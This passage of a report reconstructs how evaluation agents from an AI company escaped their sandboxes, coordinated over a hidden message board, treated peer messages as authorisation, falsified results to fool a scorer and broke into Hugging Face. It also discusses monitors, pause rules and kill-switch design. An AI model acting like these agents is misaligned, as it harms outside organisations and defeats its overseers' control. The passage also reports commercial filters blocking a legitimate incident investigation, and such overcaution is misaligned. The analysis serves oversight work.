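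Most of the evidence comes from two documents published on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report includes a timestamped log of events. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and why. Two of the researchers work at METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment, and read about 1,300 records of agents' work. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion, for much of this reading, and warn that it probably made mistakes they did not catch. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its own investigation from their review, so OpenAI is the main source for what its staff knew and decided.

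### How agents in separate tests began working together

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden text as proof. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox without direct internet access and did not allow the agents to contact each other. About 95% of the agents in the intrusion used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

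The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They found they could leave messages for each other in an internal service that supplied software to all the sandboxes. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the intrusion.

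The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden texts without solving the tasks. However, they had read a published description of ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they had got each answer, so they set out to deceive it. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring, whereas OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, had described an attempt to obtain the solutions themselves (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed by handing in the text on the first day.

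The agents also began to give each other orders. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead, calling the message an authorisation in its written reasoning. The agent had paused by its own choice rather than at an approval gate, so any message that looked like permission was enough to restart it. Orders to stop were less reliable. Some agents respected a request to hold, and others ignored one. A few refused to take part in the attack at all.

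### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI had early signs of this. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On the evening of 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the software service.

About a day after the takeover, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious probing of the internal network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the software service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. This diagnosis was largely right, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

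OpenAI's report gives no reason for that advice. One plausible explanation is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert about it is easy to dismiss as expected. The responders may also have trusted the sandbox to contain the agents' activity.

Stopping the test would have done little harm, though. A halted robotaxi can block an ambulance, and a Patriot battery that holds its fire may let a missile through, but a halted test mostly just delays its owner. An evaluation with no customers depending on it is close to the kind of process that Bainbridge thought should shut down automatically.

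The agents carried on for another week, until their own traffic crashed the software service late on 4 July, the first interruption to their activity. While restoring the service the next day, engineers found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken over the service. They opened a security incident at 19:50 (all times are UTC), took the service offline, and had a rebuilt version running at 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours later. They removed the shared password the agents had been using and blocked the flaw behind the takeover. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect.

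OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response still did not know that the message board had existed or why it mattered, although the team in May and the responders in June had each seen such a board. They had repaired a damaged service without learning that their agents had been cooperating to attack it. Some of the agents they restarted came from a model that OpenAI had been training while the old board was in use.

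Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

### Inside Hugging Face

On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and posted them for the other agents. At 04:38 on 11 July, agents got Hugging Face's systems to return confidential data for the first time. By 16:07 they were running their own commands on those systems, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several. They copied source code and some private data. Hugging Face found no evidence that they tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

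At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment, including those that had been coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think something external probably stopped them, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline or budget limit. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have been responding to the attack that night. The stop seems to have been accidental, but it was probably the most effective one on OpenAI's side during the intrusion.

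Shutting down some of the agents slowed the attack but did not end it. Other agents could still read what the stopped ones had posted, and over the next 24 hours they collected more credentials and downloaded Hugging Face's source code. A week later, inside OpenAI, agents running on a different model found access keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator control of the software service. If a shutdown ends the programs but leaves their notes and stolen keys in place, later agents can use them to continue the work.

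Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July by revoking their access. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to have the agents removed from a customer's program they had taken over and used as a base. The last action Hugging Face has recovered took place at 14:14 that day, according to its account, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to separate security signals from everyday noise, and several signals taken together pointed to a break-in. It then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the attackers had done, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to a freely downloadable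 model on its own computers.

The intrusion ran over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend cover had been thinner. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on a Saturday or Sunday. Agents work at the same pace all week, so a slower on-call response at weekends regularly gives them more time to act before anyone intervenes.

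### Two companies investigating one event

After 13 July, Hugging Face knew about the attack and could lock the agents out, but it could not switch them off because it did not know whose they were. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it said it still did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI could switch the agents off but did not know they had attacked anyone. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data had been affected.

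On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool detected unusual activity by internal accounts connected with the software service. Investigators traced it to an account on an outside storage service where the agents had been keeping files, and found Hugging Face credentials among the files. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the attack. It also reported that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this moment his favourite detail of the story.

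The discovery was partly luck, because it depended on the agents having saved the credentials somewhere OpenAI would look and on OpenAI asking for them to be cancelled. If Hugging Face had recognised the server name on 13 July and sent it to OpenAI, OpenAI could have started looking for the agents six days earlier. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have been early enough to prevent the agents from gaining full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July.

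A public register of AI agents would not have helped much here, since OpenAI would have listed these agents as confined to a sandbox. They also worked partly through another company's machines, which made their origin harder to see. It would be more useful for each AI company to have a standing contact to whom victims of an attack could send evidence and ask whether the agents belonged to that company. AI companies could also help by searching their own records whenever somebody reported an attack by unidentified agents. On 17 July, a search of OpenAI's outgoing traffic for visits to Hugging Face might have identified the agents as OpenAI's three days sooner, although their use of relays would have complicated the search.

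After OpenAI went public, Anthropic reviewed its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, once it saw signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April, so detection had taken at least twelve weeks. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic had told the agents that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. The agents had not broken out or worked together. One model concluded that its target was real and stopped by itself, while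 an older one carried on. Anthropic decided much faster than OpenAI had in June, but it already knew what had happened at OpenAI. Meta disclosed a similar incident in early August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), which also mentions efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

### Halting the tests, then finding the models

OpenAI's log makes it possible to work out how long each part of its response took.

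| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alert about the earlier run, 27 June | OpenAI begins halting ExploitGym, 19 July | 22 days |
| First confidential data taken from Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI begins halting ExploitGym, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | The companies connect their investigations, 20 July | 4 days |
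| OpenAI begins halting ExploitGym, 19 July | It shuts down the last known copy from the model family, 29 July | 10 days |

The agents gained further access during the five and a half hours after the alert. According to the log, they were reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, at 14:43. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying machines, and at 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account. Like Knight Capital's engineers, OpenAI's responders investigated while the system kept running. They had less reason than Knight to keep it running, since no customers were waiting for ExploitGym to finish.

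Besides ending the active runs, responders had to prevent anyone from launching the test again, which they had done across the company by 20 July. In the early hours of that day, they removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 places where agents had been leaving messages. At 00:55, more than seven hours after they had started halting the runs, they deleted the account from 16:48.

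OpenAI then began shutting down the models themselves. On 23 July, staff reported that everything using the internal model's family had been shut down. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July, it found one more saved version from the family, which was getting little traffic, and shut it down.

OpenAI reports no harm from this last copy, but it was running for six days after the family had supposedly been shut down. OpenAI had full authority over all its own computers, and did not have to negotiate with another organisation or send an order through a jammed radio network. It needed a complete list of what was running and evidently did not have one.

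### The 30-minute rules

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, set out new rules for the company's on-call staff. AI monitors now check what agents do and, where available, their written reasoning. When a monitor detects something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams day or night. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

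Under the duty to pause, a run must stop when people are unsure about it, unless somebody can make the case that nothing is wrong. In June the run continued because nobody had made the case for stopping it. Responders no longer have to understand an attack before they interrupt it, and an engineer who pauses a colleague's expensive experiment can cite the rule as the reason.

Two further measures were still in development when OpenAI published its report. One is a set of tools for halting evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task, so that responders do not have to find each run separately. The other would automatically terminate an evaluation if the people paged do not answer within a short time, just as an expiring permission lapses if nobody renews it. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

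The new rule might not have stopped the run on 27 June. The alert was clearly genuine, since the responders had confirmed what the agents were doing. But the duty to pause applies to the most serious alerts from the new monitors, and the June alert came from an ordinary security tool. Staff who saw no need to stop the run might also have given the alert a low severity rating, so much depends on how OpenAI defines severity. It is drawing up a list of triggers that includes attempts to get around security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Both were happening on 27 June, so if such a list had required a pause, the responders could not have chosen to let the run continue.

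### Whether 30 minutes is fast enough

If everyone just meets the targets, up to an hour can pass between a monitor's first suspicion and the decision to pause:

30 minutes to notify + 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm = 60 minutes

On 19 July, a pause one hour after the 12:03 alert would have come 1 hour and 40 minutes before the agents are recorded reading the stored secrets. It could have prevented the rest of that afternoon's damage if it had reached all the agents involved.

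The first successful attack on Hugging Face moved faster.

| 11 July | What the agents did | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 03:12 | Prepared the attack | 83 minutes before |
| 04:35 | Launched it | 0 |
| 04:38 | Received confidential data from Hugging Face's systems | 3 minutes |
| 05:04 | Posted working credentials on the message board | 29 minutes |

Suppose a monitor had flagged the launch and paged staff immediately. If staff had used their full 30 minutes, they would have paused the agent at 05:05, one minute after the credentials appeared on the board. By then, pausing that agent would have achieved little, because any other agent on the board could use the credentials. If the notification had also taken 30 minutes, the pause would have come at 05:35.

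If a monitor had flagged the preparation at 03:12, the same slow process would have been fast enough. Even if staff had used both half-hours in full, they would have paused the agent at 04:12, 23 minutes before the launch. The 30-minute rules can therefore work against agents like these if the monitors detect an attack while it is still being planned. If they first detect it when it is already under way, only an automatic stop would be quick enough.

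Other steps in the log were just as quick. On 26 June, agents created two accounts with administrator powers within 22 minutes of gaining that level of access themselves. On 13 July, they forged an administrator's credentials and had a full inventory of the service's users and permissions 30 minutes later. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions spanning some 108 hours, an average of roughly 80 every half-hour. Many were probably harmless or repeated, but a person who takes half an hour to assess one of them would still fall far behind.

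### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI makes two main points in its defence. One is that the agents were running without the protections it gives its customers. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests to see what the models could do without them. It also used simpler instructions than in its products, and did not use Auto-review, the reviewer agent from its coding tool Codex. In experiments after the incident, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on.

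These results are preliminary and come from the company whose agents caused the damage. The filters are the least convincing part of the argument. OpenAI reports that they would have marked the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe, but the test required hacking, so the filters would have prevented the test itself. Auto-review is more promising if it can distinguish attacks the agent was asked to make from those it was not. The protections customers get are of limited use when a company's most capable models spend months in training and testing before release.

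OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The page would therefore have come before 04:38 on 10 July, which was about five hours before an agent shared the exposed logins. Something earlier would have had to trigger it, such as the agents' return to the internet on 8 July or the message board that followed. This is believable because the agents wrote quite openly about their plans.

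But OpenAI tested this system on an attack it had already studied in detail, and it had improved the monitors used in its review specifically to catch this behaviour. OpenAI gives no figure for false alarms, which matters when so many agents run at once. ExploitGym alone involved tens of thousands. If a monitor wrongly raised a serious alert about one in 500 of 20,000 agents, staff would get 40 false alarms, which would take 20 hours to review at 30 minutes each. Staff would soon be tempted to dismiss alerts without investigating them, much as users of coding agents approve commands out of habit.

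The monitors also depend on an accurate record of what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 records in which agents had successfully falsified some of their own actions or results, apparently as experiments in deceiving the scoring program. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with that finding unless the two reports refer to different logs. The falsifications the outside researchers found were small and obvious, and the agents showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning. A model that learned to disguise its reasoning would be harder for the monitors to catch.

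OpenAI had a correct alert and a largely correct diagnosis two weeks before the break-in, but they did not prevent it. An earlier warning on 8 or 9 July would have helped only if the person who received it had paused the run. The new duty to pause may therefore matter more than the better monitors.

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. The monitoring now covers all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

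The new rules apply only inside OpenAI. Its plan covers who decides whether to notify outsiders whom its agents may have harmed, but doesn't set out a way for an outsider to have agents paused. A company in Hugging Face's position would still have to work out whose agents were attacking it before it could ask anyone to stop them.

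## Sending a stop order to a thousand software agents

OpenAI needed ten days to shut down one family of models on its own computers. Stopping agents that belong to several companies is harder, and a hypothetical case helps show why.

Suppose five companies use three cloud providers to run 1,000 agents that trade goods on an online marketplace. People started 700 of the agents, and those 700 started the other 300 as sub-agents. Each agent begins an order every 20 seconds, and no order takes longer than 10 seconds. A currency converter that all the agents use starts returning wrong exchange rates, so they trade at the wrong prices. The marketplace's duty manager notices and decides to stop all 1,000 agents, which the companies have agreed in advance she may do.

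Few real deployments are this interconnected yet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, reports that the selection of companies consulted rarely connected agents to each other on purpose.

### Finding the agents

The manager needs a list of the agents. The marketplace has a record of which accounts have logged in, but forty agents may share one account, and one person may own many accounts. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

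Login tokens, which let a program use someone's account, do not solve this. Chan, Wei and colleagues point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that a token works with only one service and cannot link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. Internet addresses do not solve it either, because they change and several users can share one.

Chan and colleagues propose giving each running agent its own ID. Two copies of the same program would have different IDs, because they may serve different users and behave differently. The ID could also link to a person or company responsible for the agent, as a number plate links a car to its registered owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it when needed, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

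The most useful entry for the manager would be an address where she can send a stop order. Chan and colleagues leave open whether there should be a registry of agent IDs, and whether anyone who has an ID should be allowed to contact the agent. A good reason for caution is that attackers could use IDs to pick out valuable agents and their users.

The 300 sub-agents are harder to list than the 700 agents that people started. If each of the 700 starts a sub-agent every ten minutes on average, 70 new ones appear every minute, so a list that is one minute old is missing 70 sub-agents. The companies therefore have to block new sub-agents from being created before working through the list.

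Reid and colleagues warn that when someone terminates a supervising agent, its sub-agents can keep running unsupervised. They recommend recursive shutdown, in which an agent that receives a stop order passes it on to every agent it has started. This works if the supervising agent has time to pass the order on. If an engineer kills its program outright, the sub-agents never receive the order, so someone needs to keep a separate record of which agent started which.

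In the marketplace, that record may be split between companies, because when a retailer's agent hands a task to a supplier's agent, each company logs only its own side. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared identity system and a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each company would add signed records of what its agents did to the log. Technical standards exist for much of this, but outside closed groups of companies, no widely trusted body issues identities to agents.

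### The chance of missing one

Suppose the manager does have a complete list. She broadcasts the order, and it reaches the agents within five seconds, but each delivery has a 0.1% chance of failing. The chance that all 1,000 succeed is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or 36.8%:

chance of missing at least one agent = 1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

On average, the order misses one of the thousand agents. To have a 99% chance of reaching all of them in one attempt, the manager would need to cut the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.001%.

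Sending the order twice is much easier than building a channel that reliable. If the two attempts fail independently, the chance of missing a given agent falls to one in a million, and the chance of missing any of the 1,000 falls to 0.1%. But failures often share a cause. If 400 of the agents run on one cloud provider and its network is down during both attempts, both will miss all 400.

The manager can ask each agent to acknowledge the order, but acknowledgements get lost too. If they also fail 0.1% of the time, she should expect about two to be missing after one attempt, one from an agent that never got the order and one from an agent that stopped but whose reply was lost. She can't tell which is which without asking again or checking whether the agents are still trading.

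### The two generals

Computer scientists call the underlying difficulty the coordinated attack problem. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have not yet agreed on a plan and can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

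General A sends General B a message proposing to attack at dawn. A does not know whether the message has arrived, so A waits for a confirmation. B sends one but does not know whether it has arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. B therefore needs a confirmation of the confirmation, and so on.

No number of messages can guarantee that the two generals attack together. Suppose some plan worked after four delivered messages and no fewer. The general who sends the fourth attacks without knowing whether it has arrived. Since the generals must always attack together, the other has to attack even if that message is lost, so three messages would have been enough. The same argument removes the third message, then the second, then the first, until B has to join an attack without having been told about it.

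*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains this in terms of what the generals know about each other. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The paper proves that a guaranteed simultaneous attack requires common knowledge of the attack. Each delivered message adds at most one level ("A knows that B knows"), so no finite exchange of messages can produce common knowledge.

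This sounds fatal for a stop order, but it rules out less than it seems to.

| What the manager might want | Whether she can have it |
|---|---|
| A guarantee that all agents stop at the same instant | No, if messages can get lost. Uncertain delivery times also prevent it unless the agents share an exact clock |
| A guarantee that if one agent stops, all the others eventually will | No, if messages can get lost |
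| A very high chance that all agents stop | Yes, by repeating the order, if failures are sufficiently independent |
| All agents stopping within three seconds of each other | Yes, if every message is certain to arrive within the same three-second window |
| All agents stopping at 10.15 by their own clocks | Yes, if every message is certain to arrive before then. The clocks determine how close together they stop |

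The manager also has an advantage over the generals. A general who attacks alone loses the battle, so each has to wait for the other. An agent that stops alone usually does no harm, so she can tell every agent to stop as soon as it gets the order, whatever the others are doing. Even if the order reaches only 999 of the thousand agents, she prevents almost all the bad trades.

Both impossibility results in the table also assume that nobody acts without receiving a message. If they hear nothing, the generals don't attack and an ordinary agent doesn't stop. Halpern and Moses note that some facts can become common knowledge without any messages. If everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Engineers can use this by giving each agent a permission that expires unless the agent renews it.

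### Stopping by silence

The manager stops agents that hold expiring permissions by telling the issuer, the service that renews those permissions, to stop renewing them. A lost message can then make an agent stop too early, but it can't keep one running.

The idea of a lease comes from file storage. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes computers that kept local copies of files from a shared server. A lease let a computer rely on its copy for a limited time. If that computer crashed or lost contact, the server could wait for the lease to run out before letting someone else change the file. Crashes and lost messages slowed the system down but did not make it give wrong results, and short leases kept the delays small. Leases later became standard in large computer systems, and *PaxosLease Revisited* (2026) credits this to Chubby, a service Google built to coordinate its servers.

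Suppose each marketplace agent holds a permission for 30 seconds, and its clock may run up to 1% fast or slow. The worst case is an agent with a slow clock that renewed just before the issuer stopped granting renewals, and that begins a 10-second order just before its permission lapses:

30 seconds ÷ 0.99 + 10 seconds = 40.3 seconds

All trading therefore ends about 40 seconds after renewals stop, provided every agent obeys the check. The issuer doesn't need a list of the agents or an acknowledgement from any of them.

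*Bodega* (2025), which uses leases to keep copies of data consistent, requires the clocks to run at nearly the same speed but not to show the same time. The issuer must never treat a permission as lapsed before the holder does, so the manager should wait the full 40 seconds before treating the agents as stopped.

Designers can also allow for clock error by having each agent stop slightly early. In *Nerio* (2011), a method for choosing a leader among a group of computers, a computer shortens the period it measures by the largest possible clock error. An agent with a 30-second permission that did the same would stop after 29.7 seconds on its own clock, which is never more than 30 real seconds. The agent should also start counting when it requests a renewal rather than when the reply arrives, because a slow network would otherwise lengthen the permission.

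An error of 1% is a very cautious assumption. A clock that slow would lose more than 14 minutes a day, whereas the clocks on the Amazon servers used to test *LeaseGuard* (2025), another lease design, were off by less than 50 microseconds on average. A more realistic worry is that an agent could check its permission, freeze for two minutes because its computer is overloaded, and then place the order. The marketplace can prevent this by checking the permission itself when the order arrives.

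Sub-agents need the same deadline as their parents. Suppose a parent grants its sub-agent 30 seconds just before its own permission expires, and the sub-agent then does the same for another sub-agent. The last of the three could still be starting orders nearly 90 seconds after renewals stop. If each sub-agent inherits only the time its parent has left, they all stop together, including any that nobody had listed.

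The manager should still broadcast the stop command, because most agents will get it long before their permissions lapse. The 1,000 agents start 50 orders a second between them. With expiry alone, they could start up to about 1,500 more orders after she gives the command. With a broadcast that takes five seconds, they start about 250, and expiry stops the agent that the broadcast missed.

| Time after the manager's command | What happens |
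|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The issuer stops granting renewals, the companies block new sub-agents, and the broadcast goes out |
| 5 seconds | 999 agents have the order and start nothing new |
| 15 seconds | Those 999 have finished the orders they were working on |
| About 30 seconds | The permission of the missed agent lapses |
| About 40 seconds | The missed agent finishes its last order |

### What an outage costs

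An agent that stops when it hears nothing also stops when the issuer breaks down. If the issuer is down 0.1% of the time, then in a 30-day month the agents lose up to:

30 × 24 × 60 minutes × 0.001 = 43 minutes

All 1,000 lose those minutes together, although nothing is wrong with any of them.

The effect of downtime depends on how long each outage lasts. If agents renew their permissions when half the time has gone, each has at least half left when an outage begins, so a shorter outage stops none of them. Longer permissions let agents keep running through longer outages, but they also make a deliberate stop slower.

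| Length of permission | Longest outage that stops no agent | Time until all trading ends in a real stop |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | About 15 seconds | About 40 seconds |
| 5 minutes | About 2½ minutes | About 5 minutes 13 seconds |
| 1 hour | About 30 minutes | About 1 hour 1 minute |

Lost messages can also stop individual agents by mistake. If 1,000 agents each renew every 15 seconds, they make 5.76 million renewals a day. If an agent had only one attempt at each renewal, and 0.1% of attempts failed, there would be 5,760 mistaken stops a day. With three independent attempts, there would be about one every six months. Agents should therefore start trying well before the deadline, to leave time for retries.

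Running several issuers reduces the cost of outages. A later review of *Leases* points out that the original file server was a single machine and therefore a single point of failure. Newer systems spread the job over several machines, and some require a majority of them to agree. If the marketplace had three issuers, each down 0.1% of the time, and agents needed renewals from any two, independent failures would halt trading for about eight seconds a month instead of 43 minutes:

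3 × 0.001² × 43,200 minutes = 0.13 minutes

The manager would then have to get her order to two of the three issuers, which is still far easier than reaching 1,000 agents. But if all three issuers used the same faulty software, they could fail together, and the eight-second figure would be far too low.

### Permissions for chips

Some researchers want the chips that run AI models to work only with permission. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggests a keep-alive signal for each data-centre chip. "Every minute, some message must come in" from the authorities, or the system would not operate (Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*). In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar scheme in which chips would need a valid operating licence to run (Scribner, 2026, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before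 disaster strikes*). The think tank says that versions of the technology exist but would need strengthening, and that countries would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip had it.

A chip permission would be a poor tool for the marketplace manager. Chan and colleagues note that one piece of hardware can process requests from several agents at once, so withholding permission from the chips would also cut off customers with no connection to the faulty converter. It might not stop every order either, because an agent's model often runs in one data centre while the programs it has started run in another. Without the chips, the agent could make no new decisions, but a program it had already told to place fifty orders would keep placing them.

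Chip permissions make more sense when the model is the problem and its owner wants every copy to stop, wherever it is running. Even then, an outage would be far more disruptive than in the marketplace. If every data-centre chip in a country depended on one issuer, 43 minutes of downtime a month would interrupt hospitals, banks and everyone else who relied on AI.

### Half-finished orders and revoked credentials

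About half of the agents are in the middle of an order when the manager gives her command. If they all stopped instantly, up to 500 orders would be left incomplete. A buyer's agent might have paid while the seller's agent had not yet reserved the goods.

The generals' problem does matter here, because two agents have to act together and one may stop without the other. Halpern and Moses describe the same difficulty in databases. When several sites record a transaction, they usually do so at slightly different times, and their records disagree until the last site has finished.

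This is why the agents in the case are allowed to finish orders they have started, even though this can delay the stop by up to ten seconds and let some more orders through at the wrong price. This is reasonable when an order takes ten seconds. If a purchase involved two days of negotiation, letting it finish would defeat the purpose of the stop. The designers would have to divide it into short steps and make sure an agent could safely stop after each one.

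The manager could instead revoke the agents' credentials, meaning the passwords and keys they use to reach other systems. Scribner describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that blocks the relevant credentials when an operator halts one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. This works even if the agents don't respond to a stop order. However, an agent without credentials can't cancel a reservation or return a payment, so it is usually better to let agents finish or undo their current orders before revoking the credentials. If the orders are doing serious harm, the manager should revoke the credentials immediately and have staff sort out the unfinished orders by hand.

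Revocation can also arrive too late. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000, realises during the negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000, and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. They recommend checking authority again before every important action. Between organisations with no central identity provider, there is no reliable way to announce that a credential is no longer valid. Designers of such systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

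None of this reverses the orders that went through before the stop. If the manager took six minutes to notice the fault and decide to stop the agents, the agents had already started 18,000 orders. Reid and colleagues suggest clearance periods, during which a deal is agreed but not yet final. With a one-hour clearance period, staff could still cancel all 18,000 before any goods left a warehouse.

Chan and colleagues discuss more general systems for undoing agents' actions, which they call rollbacks. Banks already do this when they void fraudulent payments. Merchants may resist rollbacks because reversible orders make planning harder. Users who know they can undo mistakes may also supervise their agents less carefully. Some harms can't be undone, such as a physical injury caused by an agent that controls a robot, or the disclosure of confidential data to another company.

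### Agents whose owners do not take part

Suppose another 50 agents trade on the marketplace, run by small traders on their own computers. These traders have not joined the five companies' agreement, and their agents have no expiring permission and appear on no list. If these agents use the same converter and trade at the same rate as the others, together they will still place 9,000 bad orders per hour after the other 1,000 agents have stopped.

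Chan and colleagues point out that no intermediary can monitor an agent running on its owner's computer. They hope reports from the people and other agents the agent deals with can partly make up for this. Commercial platforms can issue IDs to their own agents, but Reid and colleagues note that the platforms have no incentive to issue them to anyone else's.

The marketplace can still refuse to trade with these agents. Chan and colleagues propose agent channels, separate entrances for agents to a digital service. In an emergency, the service closes the agent channel and leaves the human one open. This stops every agent that uses the channel, including those whose owners nobody can identify, much as a stock exchange stops every trader when it stops matching orders. To attract agents to the channel, a service could make it faster or allow more requests through it. But closing the channel would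 not affect an agent that uses the ordinary website, and the manager could stop that agent only by closing the site to people as well.

She can close only her own marketplace. If the 50 agents buy from other sites too, the operator of each site has to decide separately whether to stop them. Reid and colleagues find that no standards body has brought operators together to arrange a halt across platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator who triggered one would have. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but that a worldwide one would be almost impossible.

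### What a person still decides

Renewals have to be automatic, because nobody could approve 1,000 of them every 15 seconds. The manager's job is to decide when they should stop. If the manager hesitates for five minutes, the agents place 15,000 more orders. A circuit breaker that halts trading when prices move too far from the previous day's could prevent most of those orders, if someone has set a sensible limit beforehand.

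The manager also decides how much to stop. She might disconnect only the converter, which would be the smallest intervention if the agents stop trading without an exchange rate. If they use an old rate or guess one, disconnecting it could make things worse. She may have to choose before she knows which they will do, a problem Nitzberg also raised with Hall. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks a company can't make a kill switch work without the right policies. Vermeer is more worried about incentives, because a company that orders a shutdown loses money and may help its competitors.

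The agents can resume by themselves when the issuer comes back from an ordinary outage, but after an ordered stop a person must decide when they restart. For the same reason, resetting a factory's emergency stop must not restart the machine. The issuer therefore has to record that a person ordered the stop, and refuse renewals until a person lifts it. Before then, someone should repair the converter and deal with the half-finished orders. The manager could begin by renewing ten agents and check their prices before she lets the other 990 trade.

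## Laws that require human oversight or the ability to shut AI down

The marketplace manager could stop 1,000 agents because five companies had agreed beforehand to let her. Legislators can require companies to accept such an arrangement without their agreement. A European Union law requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems, but this requirement does not apply until December 2027. In the United States, members of Congress and the governor of California want large AI developers to be able to shut down their models, and want officials to be able to order a shutdown. Both plans were still proposals in November 2026.

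### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 14, on human oversight, covers only "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that certain EU safety laws already regulate, or because its makers intend it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

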